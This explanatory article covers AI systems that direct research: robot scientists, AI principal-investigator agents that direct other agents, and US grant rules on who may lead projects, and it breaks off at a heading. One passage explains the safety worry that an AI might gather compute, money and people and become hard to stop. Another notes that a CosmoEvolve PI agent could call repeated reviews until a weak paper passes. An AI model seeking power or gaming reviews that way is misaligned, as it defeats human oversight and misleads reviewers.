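# Compute, laboratory access and hiring authority for an AI that directs research

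## What it means for an AI to direct research

An AI research director is an AI system that decides what a research program does next and how the program spends its money, computing time and laboratory time, whoever carries out the work. In most laboratories that job belongs to the principal investigator (PI), the person who leads a project and answers for it to the funder and the university. By late 2026 researchers had built AI systems that do parts of the PI's job. Some choose research questions, and some assign work to other AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a robotic instrument.

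Directing research means deciding what to study and how to use a laboratory's people and equipment. A doctoral student who grows a yeast strain in forty sugar solutions and records how fast it multiplies is carrying out a research task. Somebody else chose the strain, the solutions and the reason for measuring. The head of the laboratory directs research by looking at the forty results, concluding that the strain is not worth pursuing and giving its incubator to a colleague's project. This decision takes perhaps ten minutes and no skill with a pipette, but it determines what several people will work on for months.

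AI companies draw a similar line when they describe their own systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026), and OpenAI still described people as central to the work. A system could complete all of these tasks without deciding what the laboratory should study.

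### AI scientists and automated laboratories

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results. People use the term loosely. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who built the first robot scientists, wants to reserve it for systems that integrate substantial parts of the loop from hypothesis through experiment to revised belief. Under his definition, a language model does not qualify just because it writes a research paper.

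In a self-driving laboratory, software uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, and machines carry it out. The software can work without a hypothesis. For example, it can find the temperature at which a reaction gives the best yield without representing why that temperature works.

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that outside users operate remotely through software. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* distinguishes cloud laboratories, which carry out a human operator's instructions, from robot scientists, which also form hypotheses and design experiments. But an AI can send instructions to a cloud laboratory much as a person can, so it could have experiments done without its own building or staff.

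Researchers usually organize automated work into campaigns, which are series of related experiments that share one objective and one set of limits. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the field, lists an example from 2021 in which a company's control software remotely ran a robot in a government laboratory. The objective was to find good conditions for an enzyme test, and the system found them after trying only 7% of the possible combinations. People had chosen the enzyme test as a proof of concept, and the software chose which combinations to try.

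### From Adam to systems that choose their own questions

King's group commissioned its first robot scientist, Adam, at the end of 2005. Biologists knew that baker's yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes coded for them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes Adam's job as finding those genes. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of known genes to propose candidates. It then chose growth experiments to test the candidates, ran them with its own robot arms and incubators, and updated its model. It could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains that Adam selected experiments to minimize the total cost of identifying all the genes, and that people only maintained the equipment and restocked supplies.

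In the 2000s a machine was already deciding how to use a laboratory's time and materials, but within a very narrow scope. Adam could not decide that these enzymes were uninteresting and study something else.

The group's second robot, Eve, searched for drugs. It used the results of earlier screens to choose which compounds to screen next. Its most significant discovery, according to its builders in *Genesis* (2024), was that triclosan, an antimicrobial common in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites use. King traces the self-driving laboratory to Eve and the hypothesis-led AI scientist to Adam.

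Large language models then made these systems much less specialized. Coscientist (2023) used GPT-4 as a planner. According to *AutoLabs*, the planner broke a chemical synthesis goal into steps, looked up the hardware documentation and sent commands to cloud laboratories and liquid-handling robots. Accounts differ on how much help it needed. King's comparison of systems lists Coscientist's laboratory execution as fully automated, while *Materials science in the era of large language models* notes that someone had to step in by hand to run the experiment. Either way, a person set the goal.

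In several 2026 systems, at least part of the research question comes from the AI. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden described a system that proposed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. One of its findings was that glutamate slows the growth of yeast cells treated with the compound spermine. The system uses an updated version of the Eve laboratory, which now includes language models and automated reasoning. In the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), King says that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities.

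A group in Japan gave its agents more freedom. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory they built around diamonds containing atomic defects whose magnetic states respond to microwave pulses. One set of agents proposed research questions, and a "PI agent", an AI in the role of principal investigator, judged them. Over about 30 hours the PI agent rejected 75 proposals and accepted none from the first 17 batches. It finally chose a calibration question, which asked how many measurements a researcher needs before the diamond's response to any pulse sequence becomes predictable. The PI agent proved that the answer is *L*² + 1 for sequences of up to *L* pulses of a certain kind. People had built the apparatus, set its operating limits, and told the proposing agents to look for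 a mathematically substantial question in machine learning or information science in which physics was essential.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an experiment with an AI agent run on a laptop. The experiment separated three decisions that people had made themselves or shared with the AI in earlier demonstrations: setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which results to show. Fujimura set the area in one or two sentences, left the question to the agent and reported every run. All five evaluation runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of an academic workshop.

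The agent's proposals changed along with the sentences that set the research area. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agent proposed studies of caches and document retrieval. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidate questions concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a family of persistent pollutants, in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions changed too, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, a person who writes one such sentence may do much of the directing, even if they take no further part in the research.

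King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments within a question that people have fixed, which is about where Adam stood. At level 4, "research-programme autonomy", it formulates subsidiary questions inside a broad domain, while people specify the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review. At level 5, which is open-ended, the system identifies important problems for itself. The diamond laboratory and Fujimura's agent look like early cases of level 4. Neither chose its own domain or decided how much it could spend.

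### Where directing sits in the work

A list of everything researchers do helps show what else directing involves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, drew one up for the companies that build the most advanced models. The standard American catalog of jobs, O\*NET, was too coarse. Its entry for computer scientists includes tasks as vague as analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks in six phases, which OpenAI later used to sort the work its researchers hand to agents. The right-hand column below adds rough equivalents from a yeast laboratory.

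| Phase | In an AI company | In a yeast laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to carry on with, where resources go | Dropping one gene and giving its incubator time to another |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning which strains to grow in which solutions |
| Build | Code and datasets | Making the strains |
| Run | Training and testing models, keeping hardware and services working | Growing the cultures, fixing the robot |
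| Analyze | Experiments, models in use, other groups' work | Fitting growth curves, reading rival papers |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions | Laboratory meetings and publications |

Directing lies mostly in the first row. Some of it spills into Design, since whoever picks between two research ideas is steering the program a little. But an AI could do nearly everything in the other five rows and still be working on someone else's program. OpenAI's own data look like that. Agent use rose in every category between January and August 2026, yet high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced, and the company stated that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. (Volume of text is an awkward measure here. An instruction to stop a project fits on one line.)

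The decisions in the first row also recur during a project. In the diamond study, the first main experiment met all ten accuracy criteria, and a hurried researcher might have written it up. But two control checks had failed because the signal drifted during the measurement. The PI agent ruled the result inconclusive and specified a new six-hour measurement, so it was deciding what to continue and where instrument time should go in the middle of running and analyzing experiments.

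An AI can also have authority over other agents without directing their research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a supervisor agent in Station, a system where AI agents follow their own research directions. The supervisor must hold each agent to its approved direction for at least 60 "ticks" of the system's clock. It may not propose questions, recommend topics or redirect anyone toward a direction it prefers, and the instructions state that it is not a research director.

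### Limits, discretion and the authority to change limits

How much an AI controls depends on more than how much it may use. Suppose a laboratory lets an AI do up to 300 runs each month on its only mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. That maximum is the AI's resource limit.

Discretion is the freedom to choose how to use the runs within that limit. An AI that must work through 300 samples on a chemist's list has no discretion. It has a great deal if it may abandon the list after run 40 because the early results look odd, and spend the other 260 runs on a compound nobody asked about.

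Authority to change limits is the power to raise the AI's allocation from 300 runs to 400, or to take 100 from the student who has the rest of the month's runs. An AI can have complete discretion over how it uses its 300 runs but no authority to change that number. Asking the PI for another 100 doesn't count as having that authority, though there is little practical difference if the PI approves every such request without reading it.

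A system can have a large resource limit and no discretion, as when a robot screens ten thousand compounds in a fixed order. Fujimura's agent had small limits but discretion within them. It had 12 hours to produce a draft, 10 gigabytes of storage, at most two experiments at a time of up to 30 minutes each, and US$20 to spend on advice from another AI model. It chose the question, the method and whether to take the advice, but it could not raise any of the limits. A person was available to decide requests for permission, but the agent made none in the five evaluation runs.

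The size of a limit can affect an AI's choices beyond ruling out those that exceed it. In one of Fujimura's development runs, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicate data. The instructions had placed the same kinds of constraint on the run, and the agent appeared to be drawing its research topics from its own working conditions. Fujimura's next version included an instruction not to do this.

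Authority to change limits deserves separate treatment because an AI that has it can undo the limits. Once the AI can reassign runs on the spectrometer, the monthly limit of 300 runs no longer constrains it, and it can take any runs that other people fail to defend. Giving the AI more discretion over how it uses its 300 runs leaves the limit in place, however well or badly it uses them.

AI safety researchers care about these resources because an AI with almost any goal could do more toward it with more money, more computers and more people acting on its instructions. A system whose goal is slightly wrong might therefore gather them and become hard to stop. One proposed remedy is to limit an AI's power, using some formal measure of what the AI could bring about. But if valuable work requires an AI to gain power, the limit would prevent that work too, and a medical research program might lose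 a treatment. How much is lost depends on which kind of control an AI needs to direct research well. Little is lost if it can do excellent chemistry with 300 runs, wide discretion and a principal investigator who answers its requests within a day. Much more is lost if the best experiments need a 301st run that same night, before the sample decays.

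## How authority is divided when a person leads the laboratory

A human principal investigator (PI) often cannot get an extra run the same night, because the PI shares authority over the laboratory with others. In a publicly funded laboratory, a funder sets the budget and the subject, and a university employs the staff and signs the contracts. Committees decide whether the work is safe enough to start and who gets time on shared machines. The PI decides most of the rest, including most of the science.

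### What the funder and the university decide

Suppose the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a university chemist's $600,000 project on iron catalysts for making ammonia. The grant belongs to the university. Under NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), awards normally go to organizations, though every proposal must name a PI. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County explains this to its researchers on a page called *Wait…It's Not MY Grant?*. If the chemist takes a job elsewhere, the university may keep the project and nominate somebody else to lead it.

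The money is also tied to a specific project. *Revision of budget and program plans*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires the university to get the agency's written approval before it changes the project's scope or objective, even if the budget stays the same. The university also needs approval to replace anyone the award identifies as key personnel, or to give part of the work to an outside organization that the application didn't include. A PI needs approval to leave the project for more than three months or to cut the time spent on it by 25%. OpenGrants' *Managing the Award*, a guide for grant recipients, explains that the agency chose a specific project, often because of who would do it, so a different project requires a different decision.

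The chemist therefore can't turn the ammonia grant into a battery grant, but has a lot of freedom within the approved subject. In *Award Administration*, NSF tells PIs to "feel free to pursue interesting and important leads" and to switch to an approach that looks more promising. If nickel starts to look better than iron, the chemist can probably try nickel without prior approval, but must notify the university and NSF if this is a significant change of method. No exact line separates a new method from a new objective, so a cautious university will ask NSF when a change could be either.

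Similarly, a university can usually move grant money among salaries, travel and supplies. On grants above a certain size, the agency may restrict such transfers once they total more than 10% of the budget ($60,000 for the chemist). Agencies differ in how strict they are. The National Cancer Institute's *Prior Approval Requests* (2020 version) let recipients move money between categories if the spending advanced the project and stayed within the total budget and approved scope. The institute's parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), is stricter about buildings. Its *Prior Approval Requirements* require recipients to ask before shifting more than 25% of a budget period's total into alterations and renovations.

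So the PI has wide discretion but almost no authority to change limits. At NSF, the PI can't even request a change alone. An administrator with the power to commit the university must sign any request to change the scope, replace the PI or change the PI's time on the project. At NIH, only a grants management officer can give a valid answer, and a university that acts on anyone else's word does so at its own risk. The federal rule normally gives the agency 30 days to reply. An AI research director that needed a new scope by the next morning would need a faster answer than human PIs can normally expect.

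The university runs its own checks on spending. NSF expects administrators to review expenditures, preferably in advance, to make sure that each is reasonable and does not change the project's scope. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai (2025) keeps a table that separates the approvals it gives itself from those NIH gives. As the employer of the laboratory's staff, the university also has duties under employment law.

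The funder can also end the project. Federal rules already let an agency terminate an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the award's terms say so. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule under which senior appointees would check grants against the agency's priorities before it issued them, and the agency could terminate a grant whenever it judged this to be in its own interest (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). Congress has barred OMB from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' organization that opposes the rule. NSF drafted matching changes to its own guide and then withdrew them (van Deelen, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align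 With OMB, for Now*, 2026). But FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, pointed out that deleting "changes in priorities" from NSF's guide leaves the termination power in place, because the guide still refers to the federal rule that grants it.

### Whether an AI could be the principal investigator

Neither NIH nor NSF lets an AI serve as principal investigator (PI), and no funder is known to have done so. The barrier is the word "individual" in the agencies' definitions. NIH's *Recipient Staff* defines a PI as "an individual designated by the applicant organization" with the authority and responsibility to direct the project. NSF's *Definitions of Categories of Personnel* also refers to individuals, whom the institution designates and NSF approves. Neither definition mentions AI. In 2022 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that "individual" in patent law means a human being,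 so an AI cannot be an inventor. That ruling does not cover grants, but a university's lawyers would probably read the grant definitions the same way.

Other requirements would disqualify an AI even if that word did not. NIH allows a PI who is not an employee of the university only if the university has a formal written agreement with that PI, and an AI cannot enter into one. The University of San Diego requires its lead PIs to be employees.

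Agencies can rewrite such definitions. NIH's regulation once limited a project to a single PI, and the agency amended it to allow several (*Grants for Research Projects*, 2009). It could amend the definition again to let an AI serve alongside a person. But the person would still be responsible for the whole project, including the AI's decisions, because under NIH policy having more than one PI does not reduce the responsibility of any of them.

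A more likely arrangement is that a person keeps the title and follows the AI's advice. NSF wants the PI to be "continuously responsible" for the project and closely involved in it, which rules out a PI in name only. In practice, the minimum involvement can be low. Northern Arizona University expects a PI who is away from a project to keep managing it personally, and gives less than weekly contact with project staff as an example of too little. A PI could talk to the staff every Friday and still approve whatever the AI had suggested. The federal rule on the PI's time would apply to some of these cases, because a PI who handed the project to an AI and cut their own time on it by a quarter would need approval. But a PI could let the AI choose the next six months of experiments without cutting their hours that much, since making that choice may take only a morning.

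NIH sets stricter limits on AI in the grant proposal, where the choice of what to study becomes official. NIH (2025) issued a policy on AI in applications after noticing that some researchers might be using AI to produce more of them. According to AERA's summary, *NIH Issues Policy on Supporting Fairness and Originality in Research Applications*, NIH does not treat an application as original if AI significantly developed it or specific parts of it. If NIH discovers this after making the award, it may pursue a research misconduct case. It also accepts no more than six applications a year from any one PI. The word "significantly" leaves room for some help, and the policy concerns applications, so a PI who wins a grant unaided could still let an AI choose experiments within the grant's aims.

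### Committees that can refuse

Some decisions belong to neither the PI nor the university's president. Most federally funded research on people in the United States needs the approval of an institutional review board. The board must include someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. University officials may stop a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected. Members with a conflicting interest cannot take part in a review, so a PI who sits on the board cannot vote on their own experiment. NIH does not accept a conditional or interim approval date from a board, according to Chapman University's *Proposal Preparation Updates From Federal Sponsors*. Other committees review work with live animals and with recombinant DNA (DNA assembled from different sources). An AI with all of a PI's powers would still have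 to apply to these committees.

Committees also allocate time on shared machines, in this case because there isn't enough for everyone. A PI with a full grant may still have no nights on a telescope and no shifts at a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. To get them, the PI writes a separate proposal that requests a number of hours and justifies it. Other scientists rank the requests. At the Hubble Space Telescope, panels do this without seeing the applicants' names, so they could not tell from the names whether an AI had picked the targets. The director of the institute that runs the telescope's science program makes the final allocation. The US Department of Energy's INCITE program also uses expert review to allocate up to 60% of the time on its most powerful supercomputers.

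Months often pass between a proposal and the first observation, so many observatory directors hold back some hours to grant at short notice, for example when a star explodes. The astronomer gets a quick answer without gaining any power over the schedule, because the director can still refuse. This arrangement is a useful precedent for handling the sample that decays overnight.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

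Journals have had to decide whether an AI can be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. Fujimura's question-choosing agent would have a good case for meeting the first two conditions, but it fails the last. Since 2023 the committee has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. *Nature* gave much the same reason when it barred language models from authorship in January 2023. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, added that an AI cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity.

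Accountability here means that a reader can ask an author about a doubtful figure two years later, and that an author who made the figure up can lose their job. An AI might well explain the figure better than its human colleagues could, but it has no job to lose. King, who expects machines to automate Nobel-quality discoveries, still counts moral responsibility among the things human scientists do better.

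Accountability can also be weak among people. Some particle physics papers have several thousand authors, most of whom could not defend a given plot. But each author has an employer and a reputation, and an investigator can question them one by one until someone has to answer for the plot.

In October 2025, James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues reversed the authorship rule for one day. Their online conference, Agents4Science, required an AI as the first author of every paper, allowed people as co-authors, and used AI systems as reviewers. Each submission had to state how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from AI. The organizers presented the event as an experiment in what AI can do as an author and reviewer when it fills those roles openly.

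### A funder that pays for AI scientists

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) requires a similar kind of disclosure in its grants. Its call for proposals, *AI Scientist*, asked for systems that could take an idea through laboratory experiments to a written report, and offered each team up to £500,000 for at most nine months. Students and people without an institution could apply, provided that they already had a working system. Every proposal had to state how much human involvement the team expected, and every final report must clearly acknowledge what any person did.

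The call drew 245 applications, more than any earlier ARIA call. The agency doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million and chose 12 projects, according to ARIA's *AI in Science*. The projects include work on Alzheimer's drugs, battery life and quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays. Each team works on one problem it expects its system to solve and another that will probably be hard for it. The applicants proposed these problems, and ARIA fixed the money and the time, so the AI systems work within limits, much as the chemist does.

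ARIA's call set no minimum for human control, so a team could let its system choose every experiment as long as the team reported this. The American definitions of a PI require a responsible person but not an account of which choices a machine made. A funder will probably learn more about who directed the research from ARIA's approach, while the American approach gives the funder someone to contact when a project goes wrong.

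### Who holds each decision

In the table, "custom" means that researchers normally make the choice themselves, but no general rule stops them from adopting an AI's choice.

| Decision | Who makes it today | What keeps it with a person |
|---|---|---|
| The size and subject of a grant, and whether to end it early | The funder | Rule: authorized officials make and change awards |
| Who leads the project | The university names a PI and the funder approves | Rule: NIH and NSF require an individual |
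| What a grant proposal contains | The PI | Rule at NIH against proposals that AI significantly developed; policies vary elsewhere |
| Whether to ask the funder for a change | The university, usually at the PI's request | Rule: a university official signs |
| Moving money between budget lines | The PI suggests it and the university approves; some transfers also need the funder | Rule for the approval, custom for the suggestion |
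| Hiring people and signing contracts | The university, often on the PI's choice | Rule for the signature, custom for the choice |
| Buying supplies | The laboratory chooses and the university checks; some DNA suppliers also screen orders | Rule for the university's check, custom for the choice |
| Whether research on people, animals or recombinant DNA may start | Review committees | Rule: federal requirements for review |
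| Time on a shared telescope, synchrotron or supercomputer | Expert panels rank requests and the facility awards time | Each facility's own policy; custom for what to request |
| Who counts as an author | The researchers, within the journal's policy | Rule: many journals bar AI authors |
| Which lead to follow within the approved subject | The PI | Custom, though NSF expects the PI to stay closely involved |
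| Which experiment to run next | The PI, students and staff | Custom; in self-driving laboratories, software already chooses |

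## AI principal investigators that direct other AI agents

An AI principal investigator can add ten AI agents to its team in seconds, whereas a human one who wants another worker needs money in the budget, a job advertisement and the university's approval. Starting an agent takes little more than written instructions and some computing time. Several groups have built laboratories in which one AI agent directs others, and these differ mainly in what the lead agent may do to the rest. This section starts with the diamond laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo because its builders recorded who decided what at nearly every step.

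### Six roles in the diamond laboratory

Mansouri and colleagues divided the work among six kinds of agent. Proposers wrote candidate research questions. The PI agent judged the questions and developed the theory behind the one it picked. A computational researcher checked the mathematics on a supercomputer. An experimentalist wrote the instrument's control software and took the measurements, and reviewers read the finished manuscript. A manager passed documents between the other agents and helped plan the experiment. A separate safety agent had to approve an experiment before it could start.

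Each agent was an AI model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. The PI agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6, while the manager and the experimentalist ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The PI agent was a series of conversations, with a new one for each batch of proposals. The conversation that accepted a question continued as PI for the theory and the experiment. Each new conversation started without the history of earlier rejections, whereas a person who had turned down sixty proposals might have accepted the next one out of fatigue.

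The PI agent had very little direct access to equipment. It read reports, while the raw measurements stayed on the instrument's computer. The manager had the remote logins to the experimentalist and the supercomputer. The PI agent's authority consisted of written verdicts, which the other agents had instructions to act on.

### Choosing a question

Each proposer received a short description of the apparatus and worked without seeing the others' ideas. The system started ten proposers at a time, sent the PI agent the first five proposals to arrive and stopped the remaining proposers. The PI agent judged each batch on novelty, logic, importance and whether the laboratory could test the idea. It repeatedly rejected whole batches. Some proposals repeated known results or contained false claims, and others were trivial or had no feasible test.

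Many of the 75 rejected proposals were variations on a few ideas. After twelve assessments in a row without a winner, the manager reviewed the PI agent's verdicts, listed the ideas that kept failing and barred them from later proposals. Those ideas had accounted for 52 of the 56 fresh proposals up to then. The next nine proposals covered seven directions that no proposer had tried. The manager could not accept or reject questions itself, but the ban changed which ones the PI agent had to choose from.

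The winning question came from a rejected proposal. The PI agent named it as the best starting point, and six new proposers received it with the PI agent's criticism. One proposer replaced an approximation in the original with a formula that took full account of the pulse sequence, and the PI agent accepted the result. A single search can't show how many of the other rejected proposals were also worth revising.

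### Why ten measurements are enough

The defects in the diamond behave like tiny magnets, which physicists call spins. Microwave pulses turn the spins, and the light the diamond gives off reveals their average state. An experimenter can vary the phase of each pulse, the point in its cycle where the wave starts. The spins don't all respond alike, and nobody knows the exact mix of errors.

Even so, by the PI agent's formula, *L*² + 1 measurements are enough to predict the average response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses. For up to one pulse, that means two measurements, one with no pulse and one with a single pulse, whose phase doesn't affect the signal. For up to three pulses, it means ten.

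The proof shows that a spin's response to any allowed sequence is a weighted sum of its responses to *L*² + 1 well-chosen sequences. The weights are the same for every spin, so they also work for the average over all spins, whatever their errors. A straight line is a simpler example, since two points on it determine all the others. Fewer than *L*² + 1 measurements aren't enough, because two diamonds with different errors could match on every measured sequence but differ on an unmeasured one.

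The accepted proposal had a looser bound of 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 measurements, or 91 for three pulses. The PI agent cut this to the exact minimum of 10. The saving grows with longer sequences. With six pulses and five possible phases, fixing the first phase leaves 3,907 possible sequences, and 37 measurements predict all of them.

The proof assumes that each spin keeps the same errors throughout a sequence. The PI agent designed a test of what happens when this assumption fails and had another agent, the computational researcher, run it on TSUBAME 4.0, a supercomputer in Japan. In the six-pulse case tested, the prediction error stayed within the measurement noise as long as the hidden disturbance turned the spins by no more than about 1.2 degrees.

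### The run that passed and did not count

The laboratory then had to test the law on a real diamond. The first design used measurements from which ordinary interpolation could predict the four target signals. A correct prediction would not have favored the new law over interpolation, so the PI agent rejected the design. The manager proposed a redesign. The PI agent chose five three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones for which the law and interpolation gave different predictions. It set the prediction rules and the criteria for success before anyone took data.

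The first main run took six hours, and the PI agent ruled it inconclusive despite its accuracy. In the failed control checks, the instrument shifted the phase of every pulse by the same amount, which should leave the signal unchanged.

The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone in the laboratory switched on the lights. The instrument alternated between two programs every ten minutes, so they ran at different points in the drift.

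The agents had probably made this problem worse. The original plan used randomized 66-second cycles, which would have spread the drift more evenly between measurements, but the manager and the PI agent discussed the plan and switched to the ten-minute blocks.

The experimentalist ran two short pilots. The first still failed the phase checks, and the second passed after the experimentalist put all the phase changes into one program. The PI agent's six-hour repeat used a randomized order and the same criteria for success. It passed every accuracy criterion and every control. For one combination of the four target signals, the law predicted 39.7 ± 1.3 thousandths of a light count per shot, the interpolation methods predicted zero, and the instrument measured 40.0 ± 0.4.

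The PI agent was judging a test of its own theory. A human PI in that position has an interest in accepting the first run, and laboratories try to guard against this by fixing the rules in advance. The Tokyo agents' protocol classed any run with a failed control as inconclusive, so the PI agent only had to apply a rule it had set before it saw the data. Following such a rule takes modest judgment, but many human researchers have failed to do it.

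### What people supplied and what the agents controlled

People built the apparatus, wrote the description of what it could do, and set the safety agent's limits on voltage and power. They also designed the system of roles, with instructions for each role on its task, its output and the criteria for judging that output. The instructions partly narrowed the search from the start by ruling out ideas that earlier projects had explored.

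Within those bounds, the agents chose the question, developed the theory, specified and ran the supercomputer jobs, designed the experiment, took the measurements and decided when to stop. The PI agent could use another six hours of instrument time because it didn't trust the data from the first six, and it later judged the evidence sufficient for the paper. It could not raise the voltage limit or overrule the safety agent. The human authors take full responsibility for the claims, as journals require.

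### Other ways to put an AI in charge of agents

In the Virtual Lab, which researchers from Stanford University and Chan Zuckerberg Biohub San Francisco described in *Nature* in 2025, the PI agent picks its own team, whereas the Tokyo system came with its roles already filled. A person gives the PI agent a scientific problem, and it creates agents with the expertise the problem needs. For a project on the virus that causes COVID-19, it created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning specialist, according to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025). Every project also has a critic to find faults. The PI agent set the agendas for the team's meetings and synthesized the discussion, according to the commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2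 variants*.

The agents decided early on to design nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, because smaller molecules are easier to model on a computer. They designed 92, which people made and tested in a physical laboratory. Two showed particular promise against recent variants of the virus, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*.

People wrote only about 1% of the words in the Virtual Lab's discussions, but that figure understates their role. They chose the problem, told the agents to avoid ideas too extravagant to test, and did all the laboratory work. The PI agent could create new specialist agents by itself, but when the agents wanted a piece of software, they had to ask the researchers to build it in.

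CosmoEvolve, a system first used for research in cosmology and astronomy, gives its PI agent much less freedom. Xu (2026), in *CosmoEvolve*, describes a laboratory with one PI agent and, in current use, three "student" agents. (Xu, a cosmologist at Cambridge, lists the programming agent Claude Code as the second author.) In each round, the PI agent picks one of six actions:

- hold a group meeting
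- meet one student
- assign a task
- ask a student for a paper
- send the papers out for review
- finish the session

The PI agent can't write files or run code. It sees a summary of the laboratory's progress and the last ten messages, but not the students' private notes or the text of their papers. It also can't interrupt anyone. If it assigns a task to a busy student, it has to wait until the student finishes the current block of work. If the software that reads the PI agent's decisions can't parse one, the software calls a group meeting.

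Limiting the PI agent to six options reduces the damage a bad decision can do, but the agent still made poor choices. Xu reports that it held too many group meetings when it should have assigned tasks, left papers without review for many rounds, and ended sessions too early when the budget was tight. The options also leave at least one loophole. Two AI reviewers score each paper, and a second review of the same paper can reverse the decision, so a PI agent could call reviews until a weak paper got through by luck.

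The Supervisor in Station holds other agents to the research directions they chose, but it can't run experiments or publish papers. An agent that wants to change direction early must ask the Supervisor, which has instructions to refuse unless the work has become impossible, for example because necessary software is missing.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* tested this arrangement on three recent machine learning papers. The agents received each paper's main question but not its results, and had no web access. Station recovered 62.7% of the papers' main findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a "root" agent hands out tasks and redirects the other agents as results come in, recovered 15.4%. On average, Codex had at least as much time for experiments as Station. Codex wrote less text over a full run, but Station had reached 61.2% a third of the way through, when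 the two had written similar amounts.

These results don't show that an AI directs better with less authority. Station mixes models from three companies, while the Codex system used only OpenAI's, and their working methods differ in many other ways. The developers also ran Station on one task without the Supervisor and without the periodic self-reviews that agents must write. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project length fell from 67 ticks of the system's clock to 55.5. The two mechanisms together therefore seem to help, although nobody has separated their effects. The Codex system recovered only 6.1% on that task, so most of Station's lead had some other cause.

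The Supervisor also can't stop an agent from pursuing a bad idea. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The Supervisor's instructions are to approve almost any complete proposal and then hold the agent to it. This keeps agents from switching from a hard question to an easier one, but it also keeps them working on trivial questions. Someone with the power to choose directions could have stopped the trivial projects, if their judgment was better than the agents'.

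Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, doubt that any single agent could have good enough judgment to direct thousands of others, because it would need to know in advance which questions will prove productive. Their system, Research City, has a few hundred PI agents that compete for compute grants. A person called the mayor publishes a call for proposals with a budget, and each PI agent in the invited laboratories may submit a proposal or write an argument for declining. Three AI judges score the proposals, and each winner directs a group of roughly a hundred agents. The mayor decides how much compute is available and which laboratories to invite, but doesn't assign tasks.

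In the first trial, the mayor asked for improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. The PI agents settled on a method that builds a large model from a smaller, trained one. One laboratory reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute, but other laboratories in the system disagree about the result. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with a central planner using the same amount of compute, so their case against planners still rests mostly on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

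The mayor based each later call on the laboratories' papers, and the calls became more specific as the papers did. The PI agents therefore helped shape their next instructions, though only the mayor could issue them.

| Agent in charge | What it may do with other agents | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| PI agent, Tokyo | Reject their questions and designs, order checks and repeat measurements | Exceed the safety agent's limits |
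| PI agent, Virtual Lab | Create specialists and lead their meetings | Give them new tools |
| PI agent, CosmoEvolve | Meet them, assign tasks, ask for papers, start reviews, end the session | Interrupt them, write files or run code |
| Supervisor, Station | Approve proposals and refuse changes of direction | Suggest a direction or run experiments |
| PI agent, Research City | Direct about a hundred agents on a project that has won a grant | Assign work to other PI agents or enlarge the pool of computing |

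### Creating an agent and hiring a person

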